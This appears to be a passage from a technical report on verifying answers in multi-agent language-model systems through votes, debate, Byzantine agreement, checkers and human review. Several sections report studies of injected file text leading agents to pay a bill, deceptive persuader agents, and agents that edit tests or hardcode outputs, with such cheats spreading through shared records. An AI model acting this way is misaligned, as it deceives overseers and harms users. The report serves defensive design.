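Discussion made things worse when every agent used the same altered file. One task was to update an address and do nothing else. Text planted in the file led the agents to a bill. An agent working alone read the bill but only updated the address. When five agents debated, two initially recommended paying the bill, and after one round all five did. The orchestrator then sent the money.

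One defence is to give each agent a separate source. With three agents, an attacker then has to poison two sources to win the vote. But separate searches can return the same page, so the program should count answers that rely on the same document as one piece of evidence.

### What Byzantine agreement guarantees

Computer scientists have long studied how machines can agree when some of them send false messages. In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described this as a problem of generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger, although some of them are traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, who tell one another what they received. The protocol has to guarantee two things:

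- All loyal lieutenants carry out the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they carry out the commander's order.

Lecture notes from Imperial College London show that with three generals, one traitor is enough to make this impossible. Suppose lieutenant 1 receives an order to attack, but lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. Either lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Because lieutenant 2 may be lying, lieutenant 1 has to attack. But if the commander is the traitor, lieutenant 2 has to retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

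A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant has three reports of the order, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones still have two true reports each. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. In general, tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 participants, so nine agents can tolerate two and ten can tolerate three. Signed messages relax this condition, because then nobody can misreport an order.

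Many language model systems avoid the problem by having one program collect the answers and show everyone the same list, but that program must then be trustworthy. When Liu and colleagues gave the orchestrator malicious instructions, it replaced every answer that had been right without the attack. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) warns that systems with a leader can also adopt a bad leader's poor answer, or lose time when several bad leaders serve in a row.

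Byzantine agreement guarantees only that the honest participants reach the same decision. If they all start with the wrong date from the altered contract, the protocol ensures they agree on that date.

The guarantee also requires honest participants to follow the protocol exactly, which language models may not do. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4 to 16 agents built on small Qwen models could settle on one of their starting numbers within 50 rounds. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, even though all the agents were honest and no number was better than another. With disruptive agents added, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely agreed on an invalid number. It is safer to let ordinary code run the protocol and have the models supply only the answers.

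### One persuasive agent among honest ones

In a debate, a dishonest agent can change other agents' votes as well as casting its own. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested a system of seven agents. Six read parts of a long text and wrote arguments, and the seventh used these arguments to answer a multiple-choice question without reading the text. In the worst case, one deceptive agent lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%, close to the 37.9% that the seventh agent scored without help. The 92.8% is artificially high because the honest agents already knew the right answer. When the agents could read the whole text and a different model gave the final answer, one deceptive agent lowered accuracy only from 97.4% to 87.8%.

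The best of four defences grouped the arguments by similarity and discarded the smaller group, which restored accuracy to 82% in the worst case. This works if most of the arguments are honest. If only one agent has noticed a trap in the question, this defence may discard its argument.

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, trained a small model to argue for wrong answers and put it in debates with three honest agents. The honest agents' accuracy on 400 MMLU-Pro questions fell from 68.9% to 25.4%. The persuader's own vote didn't count, so the whole loss came from its effect on the others. The percentages of right answers under different defences were:

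| Defence | No persuader | With persuader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 25.4 |
| Weighting messages by confidence | 67.9 | 32.3 |
| Letting the receiving agent filter messages | 68.3 | 36.8 |
| Filtering out outlying positions | 68.4 | 46.1 |
| Training the honest agents on such attacks | 71.3 | 68.8 |

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), which introduced the confidence method, reports good results even when 85.7% of the agents are faulty. Those results evidently don't hold against a trained persuader. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that the method relies on the confidence agents report, which a dishonest agent can exaggerate. The same paper proposes the filter in which the receiver judges each message, but that filter did only slightly better here.

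Training the honest agents worked much better, and it also protected them against a persuader from an earlier study. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain their persuader against the newly trained agents, though a determined attacker would. Monitoring was not an adequate substitute for training, because a model that read the debates identified the persuader in only 13.0% of them and accused an agent in 20.5% of the debates that had no persuader.

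Stronger models seem harder to mislead. In *MADBench*, three of the five agents worked together to promote the same wrong answer. This changed 28.3% of the answers that had been right without the attack with GPT-4o, 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. The three dishonest agents would have won a plain vote every time, so the orchestrator's reading of the evidence helped a lot. At most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer abandoned it. The agents in the study by Ju and colleagues were much weaker and faced a trained opponent for three rounds, rather than instructed opponents for one, which may explain the difference in results.

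Coordination also makes dishonest agents more effective. When the three dishonest GPT-4o agents each chose their own wrong answer, they changed only 11.3% of the correct answers. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) also found coordinated attacks more effective than independent ones.

The simplest protection is to collect votes before the discussion starts. A persuader can still cast its own vote, but its arguments can't affect the other votes. Skipping the debate sacrifices little accuracy even when every agent is honest. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate among three agents improved accuracy over the first vote by only about one percentage point with two models and had no clear effect with a third model, while unanimous wrong answers became more common. If a system holds a debate, it can compare the votes before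 and after. A majority that reverses during the discussion is a good reason to run a check or ask a person.

### Passing a check without solving the task

An agent can mislead a checker by trying to pass the test instead of doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the task description, so any program that passed had broken the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one altered value, but only 2.9% of similar tasks from LiveCodeBench. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognized a tested input and returned the expected value. Unlike the accidental weaknesses described in the section on running code, these failures occur because the agent fits its work to the test.

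Zhong and colleagues tried several defences:

- Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks.
- Making the tests read-only prevented edits, but agents could still write code for particular inputs.
- Stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%, while o3 still cheated on 33%.
- Letting agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person lowered the rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

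A system can give agents some read-only tests to work with and accept their code only if it passes both those tests and hidden ones.

These tricks can pass from one agent to another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed agents examples of code written by a small model that had learned to bypass the test program. After seeing ten examples from other tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the test program in 84.9% of its submissions, compared with 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 did so in up to 29.5% of cases when its first attempt failed and it could revise its code after seeing the test results.

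Hu and colleagues also worked out when such a trick spreads. Suppose each agent reads k earlier submissions that passed, and a small share x of these use the trick. The chance that an agent sees the trick is about kx. If an agent that sees it copies it with probability θ, and otherwise solves the task honestly with probability u, the trick's share of the next passing submissions is about kθx/u. The trick spreads if kθ/u is above 1, which is more likely on tasks where few honest answers pass. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, it dies out on easy tasks where u is 0.8, but on hard tasks where u is 0.25, its share initially doubles with each generation.

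### How an accepted cheat spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this kind of spread, with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The agents got programming problems from *ImpossibleBench* in which one test expected a wrong value. Vaid told them not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Honest agents could either submit a correct program and fail that test, or report the problem. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it tailored its code to pass that test.

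Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The main cause was one sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When given this sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but not the sentence.

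Once an agent could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it nearly always cheated too. Each row of this table compares two groups of agents:

| Comparison | First group cheated | Second group cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Only honest work in the record, or an accepted cheat | 4% | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, or one whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 96% | 68% |
| A cheat without a label plus a warning, or an accepted cheat plus a warning | 20% | 82% |
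| A new problem after an empty record, or after an accepted cheat | 32% | 70% |

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, most agents copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record (34%) still cheated. One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, and they often cited acceptance in their reasoning. Another is that the record shows them a method that works, even when the cheat is rejected and kept out of the results.

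Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. On a second problem, none of the agents in these networks cheated.

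How often agents cheated varied greatly by model. With one accepted cheat in the record, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% without it. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the shares were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. Hu and colleagues had found an older Claude model far more likely to copy than GPT-5.5, so a designer should test the exact model rather than assume that all models from one company behave alike.

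All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems that no honest solution could pass, and most of the experiments started with a planted cheat. Cheating would probably spread less with sound tests. Even so, these results make false acceptances a more serious concern, because one wrongly accepted answer can lead to many more. They also make agreement between agents weaker evidence that an answer is correct, since agents that copied the same trick will support one another.

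Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record would also make sense, though nobody has tested whether this stops them from spreading.

### Separate permissions and a log of verdicts

An agent that writes an answer should not be able to change the test, the test program or the verdict. The tricks in the study by Hu and colleagues worked because the test program loaded and ran the agents' files in the same process that recorded the results. A stricter program ran each solution in isolation and compared its output from outside, which blocked all three known tricks.

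A separate model can also review the code, but it should do this before it receives the test result. Hu and colleagues found that most reviewers let more cheating solutions through when shown that the tests had passed. Reviewers blocked most cheating solutions overall, but even the best reviewers rejected some genuine solutions.

Permissions should also limit what an accepted answer can do. In the address example, the orchestrator could send money although the task didn't require it. If it had only been able to update addresses, it could not have made the payment even with all five agents in favour.

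Finally, the system should log each agent's first answer, its sources, the version of the test and every verdict, in a place where the agents can't edit them. These studies didn't test logging, but several of the defences depend on it. An auditor needs the first answers to tell whether a discussion reversed the vote, and the verdicts to find and withdraw later work that copied a wrongly accepted answer. After an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, 68% of Vaid's agents still copied it, so reversing the original acceptance is not enough.

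## Combining votes, tools and people in one procedure

A system can run the methods from the previous sections one after another, so that each handles the cases the others left open. One simple procedure has four steps:

1. Several agents answer separately, and a program finds the answer with the most votes.
2. A checker tests that answer. If it accepts the answer, the system releases it.
3. If the checker reaches no verdict, the system releases the answer only if all the agents gave it.
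4. All other cases go to a reviewer, including every answer that the checker refuted.

### A thousand questions, step by step

Suppose 1,000 invented questions go through this procedure, and the vote is right on 800 of them. On average, the answers divide up like this:

| Result | Right answers | Wrong answers | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 400 | 2 | Released |
| Checker refutes | 4 | 80 | Reviewed |
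| No verdict, agents unanimous | 237.6 | 23.6 | Released |
| No verdict, agents disagree | 158.4 | 94.4 | Reviewed |

Of the answers that the checker left open here, unanimity releases 60% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The reviewers get about 337 cases. If they are right 90% of the time, they make about 34 errors, and the whole procedure makes about 59. The vote alone would make 200 errors, and reviewers handling all 1,000 questions would make 100.

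The procedure makes fewer errors than the reviewers would alone, mainly because of the checker. The checker made 2 errors on the 402 answers it accepted, where reviewers would have made about 40. The unanimity rule in step 3 mostly reduces the reviewers' workload. Without it, they would get 598 cases, and the procedure would make 62 errors in total.

Now suppose unanimity releases half of the open wrong answers instead of a fifth. The number of errors rises to 91. Other changes to the example have these effects:

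| Change | Errors | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 337 |
| Unanimity releases 50% of the open wrong answers, not 20% | 91 | 301 |
| Reviewers are right 80% of the time, not 90% | 93 | 337 |
| The checker accepts 20 wrong answers, not 2 | 72 | 322 |
| The checker accepts 200 right answers, not 400 | 67 | 417 |

Less accurate reviewers would cause about as many extra errors as unanimous votes for wrong answers, but they would also double the errors made when people handle everything. The decision whether to use the procedure therefore depends most on the assumption about unanimity. That assumption is also the easiest to get wrong, because nobody checks the released answers and the falling number of reviews looks like progress.

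The share of wrong answers that are unanimous, or nearly so, varies widely. Ding's figures for GPT-4.1, from the section on shared mistakes, imply that about 70% of its wrong majority answers on hard science questions had the support of at least 80% of the samples. At that rate, the procedure in the example would produce 112 errors, more than reviewers alone would make. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) drew four answers per question from small models. On JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian entrance exam, only about 6% of the wrong majority answers were unanimous. But 46.2% of the unanimous answers were wrong, because so many answers were wrong overall.

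A designer should therefore audit the unanimous answers that the checker left open separately from those it accepted. In the example, step 3 stops reducing errors once it releases more than about 22% of the wrong answers left open. Releasing more can still be worthwhile if reviews are expensive. If step 3 releases 50% of them, it causes 29 more errors and saves 297 reviews, or about ten reviews for each added error.

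### The methods side by side

| Method | What a pass shows | Typical failure | How the failure shows itself | Cost | How often no verdict comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | These models tend to give this answer | Shared error | Often not at all without an audit | Low | Rarely, mostly after ties |
| Debate | The agents support the answer after reading one another's reasons | Agents abandon a right answer | The first votes differ from the last | Several times that of a vote | Rarely, if it ends with a vote |
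| Formal check | The formal statement is proved | The statement doesn't match the question | Two different answers pass, or a reader spots the mismatch | High if a model must search for the proof | Often, on more than half of the competition problems in Lin and colleagues' study |
| Test or lookup | The code works on the tested inputs, or a source agrees | Missing tests, or an outdated source | A stricter test fails, or a newer source disagrees | Low to run, higher to prepare | Rarely if tests exist, often for obscure facts |
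| Human review | A person found the answer right | The reviewer overlooks an error | A second reviewer disagrees | Highest | Seldom, but reviewers may decline or disagree |

The procedure above has no debate step. Debate rarely adds much to a vote, and it removes the early disagreement that step 3 needs.

### Cheap steps first or decisive steps first

If two steps are equally reliable, only cost matters in deciding which to run first. Suppose step A costs a per case and settles a share s of the cases, while step B costs b and settles a share t. Running A first costs a + (1 − s)b on average, and running B first costs b + (1 − t)a, so A should go first if a/s is smaller than b/t. Counting votes costs almost nothing, so by this rule the system should test for unanimity before it runs the checker.

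But unanimity is less reliable than a good checker. Suppose the system in the example tested for unanimity first, and this step released 60% of all right answers and 20% of all wrong ones. If the checker's verdicts don't depend on whether the agents agree, the system would need only 480 checks instead of 1,000, and 318 reviews instead of 337. It would make 73 errors instead of 59, because it would release 16 wrong answers that the checker would have refuted. Checking first therefore takes about 37 extra checks for each error it prevents. That is worthwhile if a check is a test run of a few seconds, but perhaps not if it is an hour of proof search.

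By contrast, a judge model that can only choose among the candidates has nothing to choose when the agents agree, so calling it only when they disagree loses no accuracy. Using this rule, Agrawal and colleagues skipped judging for 74.1% of the questions in GSM8K, the school mathematics set. Judging every question would have raised the extra cost from 43.6% to 168% of the cost of sampling. On JEEBench, the rule skipped only 10.1% of the questions.

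A step that takes little compute can also go first if it can only reject answers. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes a model that discards unpromising proofs after producing a single token, and a slower model that examines the rest. The system accepts a proof only if both models do, so a mistake by the first model can lose a good proof but cannot on its own get a bad one accepted. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses the vote to choose which answer to try to prove, since proof attempts take a lot of compute. One model then translates the question up to eight times, another selects a translation that it considers faithful, and a prover makes up to 16 attempts.

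Some checks use so many tokens that taking more votes is a serious alternative. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, verifying one problem step by step used as many output tokens as eight votes, or as many total tokens as 19 votes when input was included. The verifier certified 105 answers over three runs, of which 92 (87.6%) were right. Of the 35 answers with the most agreement among eight votes, 29 (82.9%) were right. With so few answers, the difference could be due to chance.

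### When the checker contradicts the vote

In the example, the procedure should follow the checker even when it refutes a unanimous answer. Before the check, the odds that a unanimous answer is right are 480 to 40, or 12 to 1. The checker refutes 0.5% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so a refutation is 80 times as likely if the answer is wrong. A refutation therefore lowers the odds to 12 to 80, which leaves a 13% probability that the answer is right.

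Suppose the checker is instead an overly strict set of tests that fails 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A wrong answer is then only three times as likely to fail as a right one, so the odds that the answer is right fall to 12 to 3. That is still a probability of 80%, so the vote is the better guide. In both cases the conflict is a good reason to ask a person, who should check the answer first in the first case and the tests first in the second.

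A checker can also support an answer that lost the vote. Agrawal and colleagues compare two ratios to decide whether that answer should win. The first is the share of right answers that the checker accepts divided by the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The second is the odds that the leading answer is right divided by the odds that its rival is right. The rival should win if the first ratio is larger. On a sample of GSM8K questions, answers with three of four votes were right 77.8% of the time and answers with one vote 9.7%, so the checker needs a ratio above 32.4 to overturn a 3–1 vote. It needs a ratio above 9.7 to overturn a 2–1–1 vote and above 1 to break a tie.

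They then gave two judges the same prompt and the same candidates. When the small models judged their own answers, the ratio was 1.6, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.3 points compared with the vote. With the larger model gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the ratio was 47.5 and accuracy rose by 5.0 points. Asking the larger model for a free-form judgment instead of a structured checklist worked better, with gains of 5.6 points on GSM8K, 9.6 on MATH-500 and 12.7 on JEEBench. But nobody measured how accurate gpt-oss-120b would have been if it had answered the questions itself. If it does better that way, there is little reason to have it choose among weaker models' answers.

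Treating a verifier as one more voter wastes most of its value. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) replaced one of seven votes with the verifier's own answer. This replacement changes a lead by at most two votes, so it cannot overturn a lead of three, however accurate the verifier is.

A person's objection shouldn't automatically override a checker either. In the audit by Sienicki and Sienicki, an early assessment identified an apparent error in one of OpenAI's ten results, all of which had Lean proofs. The program that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a line above a symbol, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. The objection was plausible only for the altered formula, and the revised audit withdrew it. Reviewers need the original document, especially if their objection depends on a single symbol.

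### Competition mathematics

Competition problems suit the procedure because they have short answers that Lean can often check. The system built by Lin and colleagues uses Lean first, then takes a vote on the problems Lean leaves unresolved. About 99% of the answers that Lean accepted were right. On the remaining problems, the vote was right only about a third of the time with the weakest answering model, but about 91% of the time with the strongest.

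The same fallback is therefore too risky with the weak model, though it is reasonable with the strong one. A system should label each answer as proved or chosen by vote, and measure each group's accuracy separately. If Lean accepts two different answers to a question that has only one, the system should discard both verdicts and treat the problem as unsolved.

### Pipelines for research mathematics

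Research problems are also harder to check because a correct proof may answer the wrong question. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a database listed as open. The agent's own verifier passed 212 solutions. People could clearly grade 200 of these, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős meant. The other 50 relied on a flawed or misread statement of the problem, an error that a formal proof would not have revealed.

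*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. Eight of the 13 solutions already existed in the literature, and the database's "open" label is not always accurate. Models have improved a great deal since this test in December 2025, but writing better proofs doesn't correct errors in the problem statements.

The experts' time limits such a pipeline, so the filter before them matters. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how many candidates experts must read for each valid one they receive. If a share p of the candidates is valid, and the filter rejects a share T of the invalid ones and a share F of the valid ones, the number is

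1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / (p(1 − F)).

Nie and colleagues compared filters that reject at most 5% of valid solutions to a set of competition problems. Repeated votes by one model on whether a solution is correct rejected 38.4% of the invalid ones, and adding votes stopped helping beyond a certain point. Their system OSVerify, which found the mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints mentioned earlier, proposes specific errors in individual parts of a solution, then checks each proposed error separately. It rejected 70.4% of the invalid solutions, and 89.6% after they trained the checking step. If one candidate in twenty is valid, experts would read 13.3 candidates per valid one with repeated voting, 6.9 with OSVerify before that training and 3.1 after it. On research-level problems, the three methods rejected only 35.9%, 58.0% and 62.3% of the invalid solutions. The thresholds were also set using the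 known verdicts, so a filter in real use would probably do a little worse.

Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, tested a pipeline on 137 attempts to solve eight number theory problems. Programs run the submitted code and build the Lean files. A model then summarizes the written proof and the code separately, compares the two summaries and gives a verdict. With three different models as graders, false acceptances of code fell from 23.6% to 11.7% of all verdicts, and agreement with human experts rose from 54.2% to 63.3%. A grader that rated all code as "partial" would also have reached 54.2% agreement.

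On the written proofs, the pipeline made the graders stricter but no more accurate. Over 411 verdicts, it prevented about 9 false acceptances but caused about 12 more correct proofs to be rejected or downgraded. That is an improvement only if a false acceptance is at least a third worse than a false rejection. Nobody tested which parts of the pipeline were responsible, but running code, unlike summarizing a proof, produces new evidence.

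None of these pipelines treats agreement among models as final. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026), which presents a proof found with AI, likewise treats agreement among agents as a reason to check further. It states that no person has yet rederived every argument line by line.

### A code change

For a change to a program, the existing tests should run first, because they take little compute and catch many faults. But passing them shouldn't be enough to release the change. The audits in the section on running code found that 11% to 26% of passing patches were wrong, compared with about 1% of the answers that Lean accepted. Step 2 of the procedure should therefore reject patches that fail the tests and send the rest on to further checks.

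The system should compare how the agents' patches behave and pass any differences to the reviewer. Agents can't usefully vote on the text of their patches, because two correct patches rarely look the same.

If every patch fails the same test, the reviewer should check the test first. If every patch passes, hidden tests should confirm the result. A person then reviews the task description, the test results and any differences in behaviour before approving the change. Changes to a login or payment system need this approval even when all the agents agree.

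### A factual or legal question with no checker

Without a checker, the system releases unanimous answers and sends the rest to reviewers. In the thousand-question example, it would release 480 right and 40 wrong answers, and people would review the other 480. The procedure would produce 88 errors in total. If half of the wrong answers were unanimous, it would produce 142 errors, considerably more than reviewers alone would make. An organization that has not measured what share of wrong answers are unanimous on its own questions should send every consequential answer to a person.

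An answer that requires judgment may still have parts that the system can check. Suppose a tenant asks whether an e-mail is enough to end a lease. The agents should search separately and quote the passages they rely on. A program can confirm that each cited law exists and was in force on the relevant date, and a model can compare each passage with the claim it is meant to support. Deciding whether the law covers this lease takes judgment. If the answer depends on a clause in the lease, the system should ask the tenant for that clause before involving a lawyer.

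*MAVERICK* (Dong, Yao and Dong, 2026) automates the first of these checks. Three agents with different evidence sources and criteria examine each reference, and the system releases it only if all three agree. Unclear cases go to a person. In a test with 5,094 references, 93.4% got a clear verdict, and the system released none of the 1,280 fabricated ones. Smaller trials with legal citations and clinical trial registrations also produced no undetected errors. Dong and colleagues multiply the agents' error rates to get a combined rate of at most 0.0024%, which assumes that the agents make independent errors. Finding no errors in 1,280 cases only rules out rates above about 0.23%, roughly a hundred times higher. Even a real reference may not support the claim it is cited for.

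Medical researchers have tested a complete procedure on a similar task, screening abstracts for systematic reviews. A systematic review collects all the studies on a question, and people first have to read thousands of abstracts to find the relevant ones. In *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews*, Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on 28 reviews with 66,622 documents. The models judged whether each document met the review's criteria, and a program ranked the documents so that people could read the most promising first.

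The table shows how much reading this saves by the time people have found 95% of the relevant studies, beyond the 5% they would save by reading in random order:

| Method | Treatment reviews (20) | Diagnostic reviews (8) | Cost for all 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 48.1% | 52.9% | $13 |
| Vote (average of three scores) | 60.6% | 68.0% | $111 |
| Debate, then vote | 58.9% | 57.9% | $304 |
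| Stronger model picks the best answer | 51.7% | 55.0% | $1,613 |
| Stronger model grades the answers, which weights the vote | 52.5% | 59.3% | $1,613 |

The published cost of debate followed by a vote is $526, but it appears to include the first round of answers three times. The table gives the corrected figure.

The simple vote saved the most work and cost about a fourteenth as much as using the stronger model. Akinseloyin and colleagues attribute this to the differences between the three models. After the debate their scores were more alike, so averaging them helped less. The savings varied widely between reviews, and they are theoretical, because people still reading don't know when they have reached 95%.

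A system that excludes studies on its own has to be much more reliable than one that only ranks them for people to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, two single models recognized only 67.5% and 80% of the eligible studies, so people decided the cases with disagreement or low confidence. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* proposes a workflow similar to the procedure in this section. Several people first screen 10% to 20% of the abstracts and use their decisions to test three models. If the models do badly on this sample, the team screens the rest by hand. Otherwise, the system decides only the cases on which all three models agree, and a person decides the others.
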